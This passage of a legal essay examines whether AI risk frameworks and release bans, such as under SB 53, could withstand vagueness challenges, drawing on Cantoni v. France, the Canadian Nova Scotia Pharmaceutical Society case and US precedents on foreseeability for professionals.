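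Even a numerical limit can leave doubt about whether a company has exceeded it. If one team inside the company estimates the risk at 0.3 percent and another at 0.8 percent, and the framework does not specify whose estimate counts, the executives know that their staff disagree but not that they are over the limit. A judge might decide that the executives deliberately went perilously close to the line, or might compare the teams to the two equally qualified experts in *LabMD*. The company can prevent this by specifying in advance which team's estimate counts.

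SB 53 does not require proof that a developer knew it was departing from its framework, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. Requiring knowledge would make the duty easier to defend against a vagueness challenge. It would also give companies a reason not to estimate the risk, since a developer that never measured it could not know the risk was above the limit. A framework that promises an estimate before every release solves this problem, because skipping the estimate would be a breach anyone could recognize.

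### Professionals in foreign courts

Some foreign courts openly expect more of professionals. Michel Cantoni managed a French supermarket that sold health products such as vitamin C, and local pharmacists complained that only they could lawfully sell medicines. French courts convicted him, although they had not always agreed about which products were medicines. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), he argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the legal definition of a medicine was too imprecise for a criminal conviction. The court held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, especially for professionals. They are used to being cautious at work, so they can be expected to take "special care in assessing the risks" of what they do.

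The risk that mattered in Cantoni's case was the risk of prosecution, although that phrase also seems to fit AI developers. France's highest criminal court had already ruled on similar products, and a lawyer who read those rulings could have warned Cantoni. Reading past judgments about vitamin C is much easier than predicting what strangers will do with a new AI model.

Canada's Supreme Court upheld a vaguer law in *R v Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society* (1992). Prosecutors had charged a pharmacists' society and several pharmacists with conspiring to lessen competition "unduly" in selling prescription drugs. Justice Charles Gonthier wrote that a law need not let people predict the result of every case, as long as it marks out an "area of risk" and gives lawyers and judges something definite to argue about. "Unduly" met this test because courts could examine how the market worked and what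 the businesses had agreed to do. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the pharmacists thought their agreement would lessen competition unduly, if reasonable people in the business would have known that it would.

An AI release ban would have a good chance of surviving this test. A developer whose model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus knows it is in an area of risk, even if it cannot calculate the odds. American courts require more, but the difference is smaller for companies than for individuals. In *Hoffman Estates*, Marshall asked what a "business person of ordinary intelligence" would understand. In *Nash*, Holmes had already accepted a ban on undue restraints of trade much like the Canadian one.

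In all these cases, businesses could consult earlier decisions. Canadian judges had been interpreting "unduly" since the nineteenth century, and Cantoni's lawyers could have read the French rulings on medicines. Even with many lawyers, the first developer that a state sued under a release ban would have no such decisions about AI models to consult, so its vagueness claim would be stronger than that of any developer sued later.
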